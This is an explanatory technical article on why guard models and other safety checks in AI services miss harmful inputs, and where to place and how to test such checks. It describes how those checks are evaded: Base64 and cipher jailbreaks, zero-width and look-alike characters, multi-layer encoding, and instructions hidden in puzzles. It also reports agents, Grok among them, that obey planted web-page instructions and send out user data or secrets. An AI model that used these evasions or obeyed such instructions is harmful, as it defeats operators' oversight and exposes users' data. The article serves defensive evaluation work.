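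They tested it on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 3% in plain text and with 34% when both the request and the reply were in Base64. For Claude v1.3 the rates were 0% and 38%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% in Base64, because it usually could not make sense of the request. Encoding only the request had little effect, raising compliance to 9% for GPT-4 and leaving it at 0% for Claude. Much of the danger therefore came from encoded replies, [which need their own check](#where-to-place-checks-and-how-to-test-them).

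The three researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect, but the explanation fits the difference between the two GPT models. If it is right, better models will bring new gaps as they learn to read more encodings.

*Jailbroken* also argues that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against requests encoded in Base64 because it could not understand them and so could not comply. But a guard model that approves whatever it does not recognise as harmful will let through harmful text it cannot read.

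### Decoding before classifying

An operator can decode the text with ordinary software and pass the result to an existing guard model. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around Llama Guard 3. The system first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it identifies the prompt's language and, if it is Zulu, which guard models handle poorly, translates the prompt into English. Otherwise it tries every Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and keeps the version that a language detector recognises as English.

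Yang, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on prompts that used ten kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how many harmful prompts the original guard and the complete system blocked.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Across all ten kinds, the share blocked rose from 57.65% to 94.05%. False alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, or from about 3 prompts to 22.

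Fine-tuning without any decoding already reached an average of 92.31%. Even if that version caught every prompt of the other eight kinds, it must have blocked at least 61% of the Base64 and Caesar cipher prompts to reach that average. It may have learned to decode them, but it could more easily have learned to treat encoded text as unsafe, because every example in its fine-tuning data was harmful. The harmless test prompts were all in plain English, so a guard that did this would have raised no false alarms on them. It might still wrongly block a customer who pastes an encoded attachment or writes in Zulu. *DecipherGuard* leaves this question to future work, along with the added delay and unfamiliar encodings.

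### Unread or unenforced

A guard model that passes an encoded request may have failed to interpret the text, or may have detected the harmful content and approved it anyway. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, tried to tell them apart by examining the internal values of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

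They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and put each into 19 forms. Twelve were ciphers and byte encodings such as Base64, two reversed the order of words or letters, and five changed only the surface of the text, for example with look-alike or zero-width characters. Both guards blocked nearly all the harmful requests in plain text. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

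| Form of the harmful request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 71 |
| Combining marks | 79 | 25 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Each of the 12 ciphers and byte encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

To find out what the guards had registered, the researchers used an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values instead of its input or output. It computes

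score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of internal values at one point in the guard, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. The researchers fitted the probe to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the encoded ones. If it still separated the two groups, the guard had apparently carried the harmful content through the encoding. Refitting the probe on encoded text would have let it learn any other difference between the groups.

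Even the unchanged probe could score well by responding to length, because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and encoded text keeps that difference. The researchers compared the probe's results with those obtained after shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless", first across all requests, then only among requests of similar length. They also required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings that the guard's underlying language model could not decode at all.

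Finally, they tested whether the probe could have been recognising individual requests without detecting harm, since it had been fitted on the plain versions of the same 200 requests. They fitted it on half of the requests and tested it on the encoded versions of the other half, repeating this for 200 random divisions.

| Controls in place | Encodings that pass, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings that pass, WildGuard |
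|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Shuffling among similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Better than on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Tested on unseen requests | 3 | 4 |

The controls undermined the apparent main discovery, that Llama Guard recovered the harmful content of 77 in 100 requests written in one Caesar cipher and blocked none of them. Llama Guard's underlying model could not decode that cipher, so the probe that suggested this had probably responded to something else.

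A last control tested the effect of the sentence that introduced each encoded request and named the encoding. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests when they followed the sentence for combining marks, but only 25 of 100 harmful requests written with those marks, so the researchers could not treat its verdicts there as a response to content. WildGuard was generally quick to block, rejecting 45 of the 100 harmless requests even without an introductory sentence, compared with 23 for Llama Guard.

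The clearest remaining result was for zero-width characters. The probe recovered the harmful content but the guard returned "safe" in 8 of 100 harmful requests for Llama Guard and 7 of 100 for WildGuard. Without the control for item memory, the counts were 17 and 23.

Even these smaller numbers may include requests that passed by chance. The probe counted content as recovered when a request scored higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless requests would pass too. Llama Guard let through 17 harmful requests with zero-width characters, and WildGuard let through 29. If the probe had detected nothing in them, about 4 and 7 would still have counted as recovered. Llama Guard's recovered count is above that level, but WildGuard's is not. The probe did separate harmful from harmless requests in both guards overall, but for WildGuard it gives little evidence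 about the particular requests that got through.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues report no measurement of what the guards recovered from the ciphers. The probe found no reliable signal, but it detects only simple patterns at one point in the network, and the guards might represent decoded text in a way it would miss. Where the probe did find content, the researchers do not claim that the guards could have used it. To test that, they would have to remove the signal from the guard and see whether its verdict changed.

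The two failures need different repairs. If the content never reaches the guard's internal values, training it on more verdicts won't help, because it lacks the information to reach a better one. The operator has to decode the text first or use a guard that can. If the content is present but doesn't affect the guard's verdict, the developer can train the guard on encoded examples with the correct verdicts, and a decoder may be unnecessary.

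An operator can undo surface changes without diagnosing why the guard failed. NFKC normalisation turns full-width letters back into ordinary ones, so it should raise WildGuard from 0 blocked requests to nearly its plain-text level. Removing the inserted zero-width characters should bring both guards nearly back to their plain-text levels. The diagnosis matters more for developers, and for encodings that no simple rule can undo.

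### Instructions that an agent decrypts itself

An agent with a code tool can recover text that neither it nor a guard model could decode without one. The security company Adversa AI demonstrated this in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026). A web page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. When a user asked xAI's Grok to summarise the page, the agent decrypted the instructions with its code tool and followed them, sending the user's chat history to an outside server without asking for confirmation. In a second demonstration, Google's Gemini decrypted a request and produced content it normally refuses to write.

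Base64 follows a fixed public rule that a language model can learn. Decrypting text protected by modern encryption takes a long, exact calculation, which a guard that only classifies text does not perform, even if the key is on the same page. When the agent decrypts the text with its own tool, the result enters the conversation as tool output, which Adversa AI says the model trusts more than a web page. This is trust inheritance, as Schwarz describes it. It is also a view mismatch, because the model acted on decrypted text that did not exist when the guard checked the page.

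Adversa AI told xAI about the problem in June. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that the attack still worked. Google's system had become much harder to attack by then, but SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) says the researchers could not determine why. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, gives no success rates, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

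The operator can run the guard on everything a tool returns, before the model receives it. Adversa AI puts more weight on limiting what the agent can do afterwards. It recommends processing untrusted pages in a separate context without tools or passwords, recording where each piece of text came from, and requiring confirmation before the agent contacts a new address. These controls don't depend on reading the hidden text. Blocking every page that contains encrypted data would be a poor substitute, because ordinary software routinely uses such data.

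### Decoding more than once

If someone encodes a text in Base64 twice, a check that decodes it once still gets a string of apparently random letters. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, describes a scanner that caught look-alike characters, zero-width characters and full-width letters but missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses. The study proposes applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the result at each level, but it did not test this on text with several layers of encoding.

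MITRE's rule against decoding twice still applies to whatever the application passes on. Recursive decoding only makes copies for the check to inspect, and no later program should decode the approved text again. An operator can enforce this for ordinary software but cannot stop a language model from decoding text on its own.

The work can grow quickly. With k decoders and a limit of d layers, the check may have to inspect up to

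1 + k + k² + … + k^d

versions of a text. Five decoders and three layers give 156. Real inputs usually need far fewer, because most decoders fail on most text and software can discard duplicates. Two Caesar shifts in a row, for example, amount to one other shift.

The length of the text also limits how many layers of Base64 it can contain, since each decoding removes a quarter of the characters. But a small compressed file can expand about a thousandfold, so the check needs limits on size and time as well as on depth. If the check reaches a limit, it should treat the text as unread and send it to a stronger check or hold back any risky action.

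More versions also mean more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors on different versions are independent, inspecting ten versions raises the rate to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Many of those versions will be nonsense. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a guard with its own Base64 decoder, searches prompts for stretches of valid Base64 characters, but any four-letter English word without accents, such as "bank", is valid Base64 and decodes to bytes. A decoder should keep a result only if it is readable text, and counting characters per token can help choose which passages to decode.

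All these methods require a list of encodings. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the list by asking the protected model itself to restate each request in plain language, without answering it. A separate guard then classified the restatement. In principle, this covers any encoding the model can read, including new ones. The paper tested five guards and two vision-language models on 100 harmful requests, each disguised in 11 ways, some using encoded text and others putting the request in a picture.

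They counted a request as answered if any of the 11 disguises worked, as an attacker who can try them all would:

success = (1/100) · Σ max(s₁, …, s₁₁), summed over the 100 requests,

where s is 1 if that disguise worked and 0 otherwise. The average over single disguises came out about four times lower, because different disguises worked for different requests.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
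|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% |
| Best guard on the original input | 66% | 82% |
| Best guard on the restated request | 68% | 70% |

Restating the request stopped most individual disguises, but on Qwen the attacker's overall chance of success was about the same as with the best guard. Some of the remaining successes came from requests written as program code. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, 43.4% when the same requests were inside code, and 18% to 27% after the model had restated them. The restatements had evidently lost some of what made the requests recognisable as harmful.

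Checking the undecoded text as well reduced attack success to between 43% and 69%. But with most guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of a set of harmless requests. These were chosen because they sound dangerous, and Qwen alone refused 25.8% of them, so ordinary customers would get fewer refusals. No combination kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless requests.

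There may be no general solution within the small compute budget that guards usually have. *Unread or Unenforced* cites a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. Their attack uses text that the model has time to decipher but the filter does not. Check Point Research's *puzzlemask abusing plain prose as a covert ai attack vector* similarly describes text that models understood only after long reasoning and running code. A guard with the same time and tools could attempt the decoding, but the operator would pay for that work twice, so it makes most sense before actions such as a payment.

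## Where to place checks and how to test them

An operator can run the same guard model at several points between an upload and an action, and the point chosen affects which attacks the model can catch. The table compares five of these points.

| Position | What the check receives | What it misses | Delay and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At upload | The original file or text | Anything that a later conversion adds or reveals | One pass per file, however often the service uses it |
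| After the last transformation | The pixels, samples or tokens that the model receives | Content that the model can decipher and the check cannot | One guard pass per request, from a few milliseconds to over a second |
| Inside the model | The model's internal values | Facts outside the conversation, such as who is authorised | Usually under a millisecond |
| On the output | The reply, preferably together with the request | Disguised wording, and harm that a tool call has already done | A guard pass during the reply, plus a wait if the service holds text back |
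| Before an action | The tool, recipient, amount and data | Harmful replies that involve no action | Almost no computing for a fixed rule, but several seconds of the user's time for a confirmation |

Two attacks of the kinds described earlier can serve as test cases. In one, a voice note to a bank sounds like a routine question, but an alteration makes the audio language model request a transfer to a stranger. In the other, a user uploads a large screenshot that looks harmless, but shrinking it reveals instructions to email the user's calendar to an attacker.

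### Checking what goes in

A check at upload can reject a file before any other software opens it. It can also limit an image's dimensions, strip its HDR gain map or compare it with known illegal images. A cloned-voice detector gets the cleanest available copy of the audio at this stage. But OCR on a full-size screenshot won't find instructions that appear only after the image is shrunk.

A check placed after the last transformation receives the small picture with the instructions in it, so OCR and a text filter have a good chance of catching them. For the voice note, the equivalent is a guard model that takes the same 16 kHz audio as the main model, rather than a [transcript](#speech-recognition-and-what-a-transcript-leaves-out).

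A guard model may detect only the routine question even when it receives the right audio, because the attacker designed the alteration for a different model. The bank could use this by running a second audio model and comparing the transfers the two models propose. The proposals would probably differ, since CodecAttack's alterations did not carry over from one tested model to another. Running both models doubles the computation, and an attacker who knows both can try to fool them together.

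Guard models also add delay. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. They write the total wait with one guard on the input and one on the output as

wait = T_input guard + T_model + T_output guard + 2 · T_network.

If each guard takes 100 milliseconds, the model 300 and each network trip 20, the user waits 540 milliseconds. The operator can shorten this by running the input guard alongside the model, as long as the service holds back the reply and any tool calls until the guard finishes.

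### The limit on filters weaker than the model

Even a well-placed input filter cannot catch every harmful prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this for filters that run much faster than the model they protect, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

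The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that the sender can make quickly but that take a long calculation to solve. A standard version uses a number N, the product of two large secret primes p and q, and asks for the remainder when N divides

2^(2^t).

The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by pq each time. Every squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers do not help. The sender knows p and q and can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which takes far less work. With toy values of p = 3, q = 11 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The sender divides 1,024 by 20, gets a remainder of 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly.

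In the proof, the harmful instruction is hidden in such a puzzle, which is encoded in the word choice of an otherwise ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not and cannot even detect that the prompt contains one.

The theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist, not that any commercial model has it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. The case of the encrypted web page that Grok decrypted is partly similar, but Grok used a code tool, so a guard on the tool's output could have read the instructions. The model in the proof solves the puzzle internally and leaves no intermediate text to check.

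Measurements on actual jailbreaks are more encouraging. Xin and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak they tested triggered at least one filter in a full pipeline. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns prompts built to defeat every fast filter, whereas they tested particular attacks. Their finding does not mean that any single filter is enough, so an operator who wants the combined coverage has to run all the filters and accept the false alarms from each.

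### Reading the model's internal values

The theorem does not cover checks with access to the model's internals, such as activation probes. A probe also avoids one kind of view mismatch, because its input is the model's own processing of the picture, sound or text. It adds little time because it reuses values the model has to compute anyway. Khatri and colleagues' probes ran in under a millisecond. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a probe added 0.36% to the 68 milliseconds a model needed to process a picture and request, whereas a separate safety pass took about 96 milliseconds.

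Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts, because a simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, and someone places it among 900,000 tokens of harmless program code that score −1 each. The average falls from +10 to about −1, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

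The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead looks for the highest average in any short stretch of text. Leaving out the weights it gives to individual tokens, the rule is

score = the largest value of (s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10, over all positions t,

where s_t is the score of token t. The harmful request now scores +10 wherever it appears. The drawback is that a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of such stretches, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. One variant that used only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

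The table compares the averaging probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
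| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The selected probe did well on long prompts even though its training data contained none, but it missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and two-fifths of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

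They also combined the two kinds of check, so that the probe approves requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of requests gave fewer errors than either check alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The differences are uncertain because the error bars overlap. The overall error measure also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a service with other priorities might rank the checks differently.

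#### When the model changes

A probe depends on how one version of a model represents its input. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then updated the models but not the probes. Duan measured the chance that a probe would score a random positive example, such as a harmful request, above a random negative one. Storing the model's weights at lower precision cut this chance by five percentage points or more in 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, the chance fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

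Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. The information was usually still in the model, but in a slightly different form. A correction that needed no new labelled examples repaired all 111 damaged probes Duan tested it on. A bank that fine-tunes its voice agent should therefore retest the probes before release, even if the agent's answers look unchanged.

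#### When the request does not settle the matter

A probe may also recognise a dangerous topic without distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack. He trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and set their thresholds to catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

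On the pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for the Llama probe). Yet the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Both results can hold because scores also differ between topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 3 also blocks the harmless one at 4.

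Text-only classifiers had a similar weakness, so it is not specific to probes. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models on which Schwarz tried it. But training cannot supply facts missing from the request. A transfer request can be identical whether it comes from the account holder or a thief. In the voice-note attack, the request is for an ordinary transfer, so it contains nothing for a general probe for harmful content to detect.

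#### When one half of the input gives the answer away

For the screenshot, a probe needs to combine the picture with the request. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photo shows fresh food but not if the food has spoiled. *Unimodal Shortcuts* found a shortcut in all five public tests of such cases it examined. In two of them, a probe without access to the request could predict the verdict on unfamiliar pictures quite well. With pairs of requests about the same picture, a probe given only the text and a plain grey image ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one 96% of the time.

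The researchers therefore built groups of four cases by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule based only on the picture cannot distinguish the two requests about the hazardous scene, so it ranks the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A rule based only on the text has the same limit. The best probe ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups, so the model's internal values contained information about both the picture and the text.

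The probe may still be unreliable in use. When the researchers moved probes from one public test to another, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one fell to between 48% and 67%, close to guessing. A probe for instructions planted in screenshots would need to be tested on unfamiliar pictures from the service where it will be used. None of these studies tested probes on audio.

### Checking the reply

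A check on the output can catch harm that becomes visible only in the model's reply, and it works better if it also receives the request. Researchers at Anthropic found that attackers had got past separate input and output checks by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent words. Such replies can look harmless when read without the request.

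In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with one guard model that reads the reply as it appears, together with the conversation so far. They paid people to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to questions about weapons of mass destruction. The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the new one would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. A later version had five failures in 569,000 attempts, which strengthens the evidence a little.

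Reading everything with a large guard model cost 50% more than the old checks. The researchers reduced the cost by adding a first guard about a third as expensive, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the second. Relative to running the second guard on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The final version uses a probe in the first stage and a probe plus a guard model in the second. It needs about a fortieth of the compute that the single large guard uses, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Outside experts did find such attacks on the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

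A check that runs during the reply also has to act early. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with guard models on replies from one open model. The guard model Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful replies, typically after 3.4% of the text. The best probe caught 91.3%, typically after 14.3%, but it flagged only 1.7% of safe replies, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. The probe also used far less computation. A service can hold back the first few sentences to give either check time, but in a spoken conversation the user would notice the pause.

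These checks would do little against the two attacks described above. The bank's agent may report only that the transfer is complete, and the other model may give a correct summary of the screenshot while a tool sends the calendar. The operator has to check the contents of tool calls as well as the text the user receives.

### A guard that looks for a secret

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested such a check on an agent that held a made-up secret and summarised a web page. The page contained instructions to send the secret to an outside address. GPT-4o ignored all ten kinds of openly worded instruction. When the page presented the secret as a routine technical detail that the task required, the agent sent it in 40% of trials, and in every trial with the two most effective wordings.

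The researchers then put a guard on outgoing data. One version searched for the exact secret, and a normalising version undid several common encodings before searching. The attacker then asked the agent to encode the secret. The table shows how often the secret leaked.

| Guard | Encodings the normalising guard could undo | Other encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Exact match | 50.0% | 33.3% |
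| Normalising | 0% | 33.3% |

The 33.3% is an average over three encodings. The secret leaked every time with one encoding and never with the other two, because in those cases the agent did not produce a usable version of it. Testing three different encodings could have given a much higher or lower figure. The result still shows that a perfect score on expected encodings does not guarantee one on others, and that an attacker needs only one encoding that works.

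Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm is hard to recognise, for example in a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain clients. It is easy to determine whether a payment goes to an approved account, so the theorem does not rule out checking the action itself.

### Confirmation and limited permissions

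Rahman and Kim got more dependable results by restricting where outgoing data could go instead of checking its contents. If the agent can contact only approved addresses, an attacker at any other address can't receive the data, however it is encoded. The leak rate was zero by design. But the rule also stops the agent from contacting legitimate new addresses, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who can read messages at an approved one.

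Their other successful defence split the agent in two. One part, the reader, summarised the page but did not have the secret. The other, the planner, had the secret and chose the tool calls but never received the page. None of 80 disguised attacks succeeded, compared with 21.2% without a defence. SecAlign, a published method that trains models to resist injected instructions, still leaked in 32.5% of trials. Repeated runs of the same test differed by about 13 points, so these results don't show whether SecAlign did better or worse than no defence.

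The divided agent completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, but these tasks suited it because the planner needed nothing from the page. The same division would work for summarising the screenshot, since the component that reads it needs no access to the calendar. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill in the picture, the planner needs the amount and account number, and an attacker may have altered both.

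The agent then needs the user's confirmation. The confirmation screen is another view of the payment, and the user approves whatever it shows. The payment software should display the recipient and amount it is about to use, instead of a summary by the language model. It should also make the approval valid only for those exact details, so that they can't change before the payment. For the voice note, the bank should ask for confirmation in its app, because a spoken "yes" could come from the same altered recording.

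People who have to confirm every small step may stop reading the questions. The bank can limit confirmations to new recipients, unusual amounts and changes to the account. Its payment software can use facts that no guard model receives, such as earlier payments and the phone that sent the request.

Limits on permissions help when a confirmation fails. A daily transfer limit like the one on Itaú's WhatsApp assistant caps the loss even if an attacker gets past every other check. In the screenshot example, an agent without an email tool can read the calendar but cannot email it. These limits don't prevent harmful answers that involve no tool, so a service that also answers open questions still needs checks on its inputs and outputs.

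### Logging every view

An operator testing the whole system should start by saving each original test input, the result of each conversion, the exact input to each check and model, the verdicts and any proposed action. The operator should also record software versions and settings, because two libraries can shrink the same picture differently.

If the check and the model are meant to receive the same pixels or samples, the cryptographic hashes of their inputs should match. If they don't, the saved copies show where the inputs first differed. For the screenshot attack, the log would show a full-size picture going to the check and a small one going to the model. The hashes of a recording and its transcript will always differ, so the tester has to compare the transcript with the action the audio model proposed. Full logs of real customers' voices and documents would create a privacy risk, so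 the operator should log this much detail only for test inputs.

The tests should run through the deployed app, codecs and model, since a laboratory copy may leave out a conversion. They should also cover different devices and include long files, since the PDF differences affected Gemini's web chat only in long documents. The operator has to repeat the tests after an update to the resizing software, the speech recogniser or the model.

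### Attacks that take the checks into account

An adaptive attack should target the complete path, including its conversions, guards and confirmation screen. The testers should know how each of these works, because attackers may find out. The test should include some encodings, codecs and layouts that the developers of the check did not prepare for.

The report should also show how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one disguised instruction, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A single version chosen at random succeeded 52% of the time. The chance that at least one version worked was 82% with two versions and 96% with three. A service that allows unlimited attempts should plan for the 96% figure.

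### Matched clean inputs

Each attack needs a harmless control that differs from it as little as possible. For the voice note, the control is the same speaker asking the same question through the same codecs, without the alteration. For the screenshot, it is the same picture without the hidden instructions. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the altered one. Otherwise, an agent that leaks at random would make the attack look effective.

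Clean partners also reveal checks that react to the wrong feature, such as the file format, the length of the text or the presence of any lettering. In *Unread or Unenforced*, [controls of this kind](#unicode-variants-and-encoded-text-what-a-guard-model-can-read) removed most of the apparent detections. The harmless set should also include difficult cases, such as a security worker's questions about malware or a customer calling from a noisy street.

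Testers should set thresholds on a separate set of examples and report the false alarm rate measured in the final test. Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to give a 1% false alarm rate on complete replies. On new replies, the rate was 0.2% for one guard model and 6.8% for one of the probes.

### Reporting each stage

A single overall attack success rate does not show which parts of the system work. Take an invented test with 1,000 attack recordings.

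| Stage | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and resampling | 1,000 | 200 |
| Guard on the input | 800 | 400 |
| The model ignores the instruction | 400 | 200 |
| Confirmation by the user | 200 | 180 |

Twenty attacks succeed, which is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2%. If the bank removes the confirmation to make payments faster, the rate rises to 20%. Someone who had only the overall figure might credit the guard and expect little change.

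Each factor is the share of attacks that get past a stage, out of those that got past all the earlier ones. The operator can't get the overall rate by multiplying results from separate tests, because attacks that get past one check may be especially likely to get past the next. It also helps to run every check on every test input, even those an earlier check would have blocked, because this shows which checks catch the same attacks and which catch attacks the others miss.

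The report should give counts as well as percentages. Suppose a check raises no false alarms on 70 clean images, as happened with [ScaleGuard](#downscaling-images-and-sampling-video-frames). If the true false-alarm rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁷⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of it satisfies

(1 − p)⁷⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 0.042.

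If a check raises no false alarms on 70 harmless images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.2% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), or 42,000 in a million harmless uploads. With no false alarms in n images, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless images. Seventy screenshots of the same app provide less evidence than this calculation suggests, because they are not independent samples of what users upload.

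The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Rahman and Kim also tried their disguised instructions on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid attempts succeeded. Using a slightly different method, they put the upper limit on the success rate at 7.4%. They note that they could not tell from the test which part of the product stopped the attacks.

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what the check does with the inputs it flags. Blocking 42,000 harmless uploads in a million would be a serious fault in a photo service. Sending the same number to a second guard model would use some computing time, but most users would not notice.
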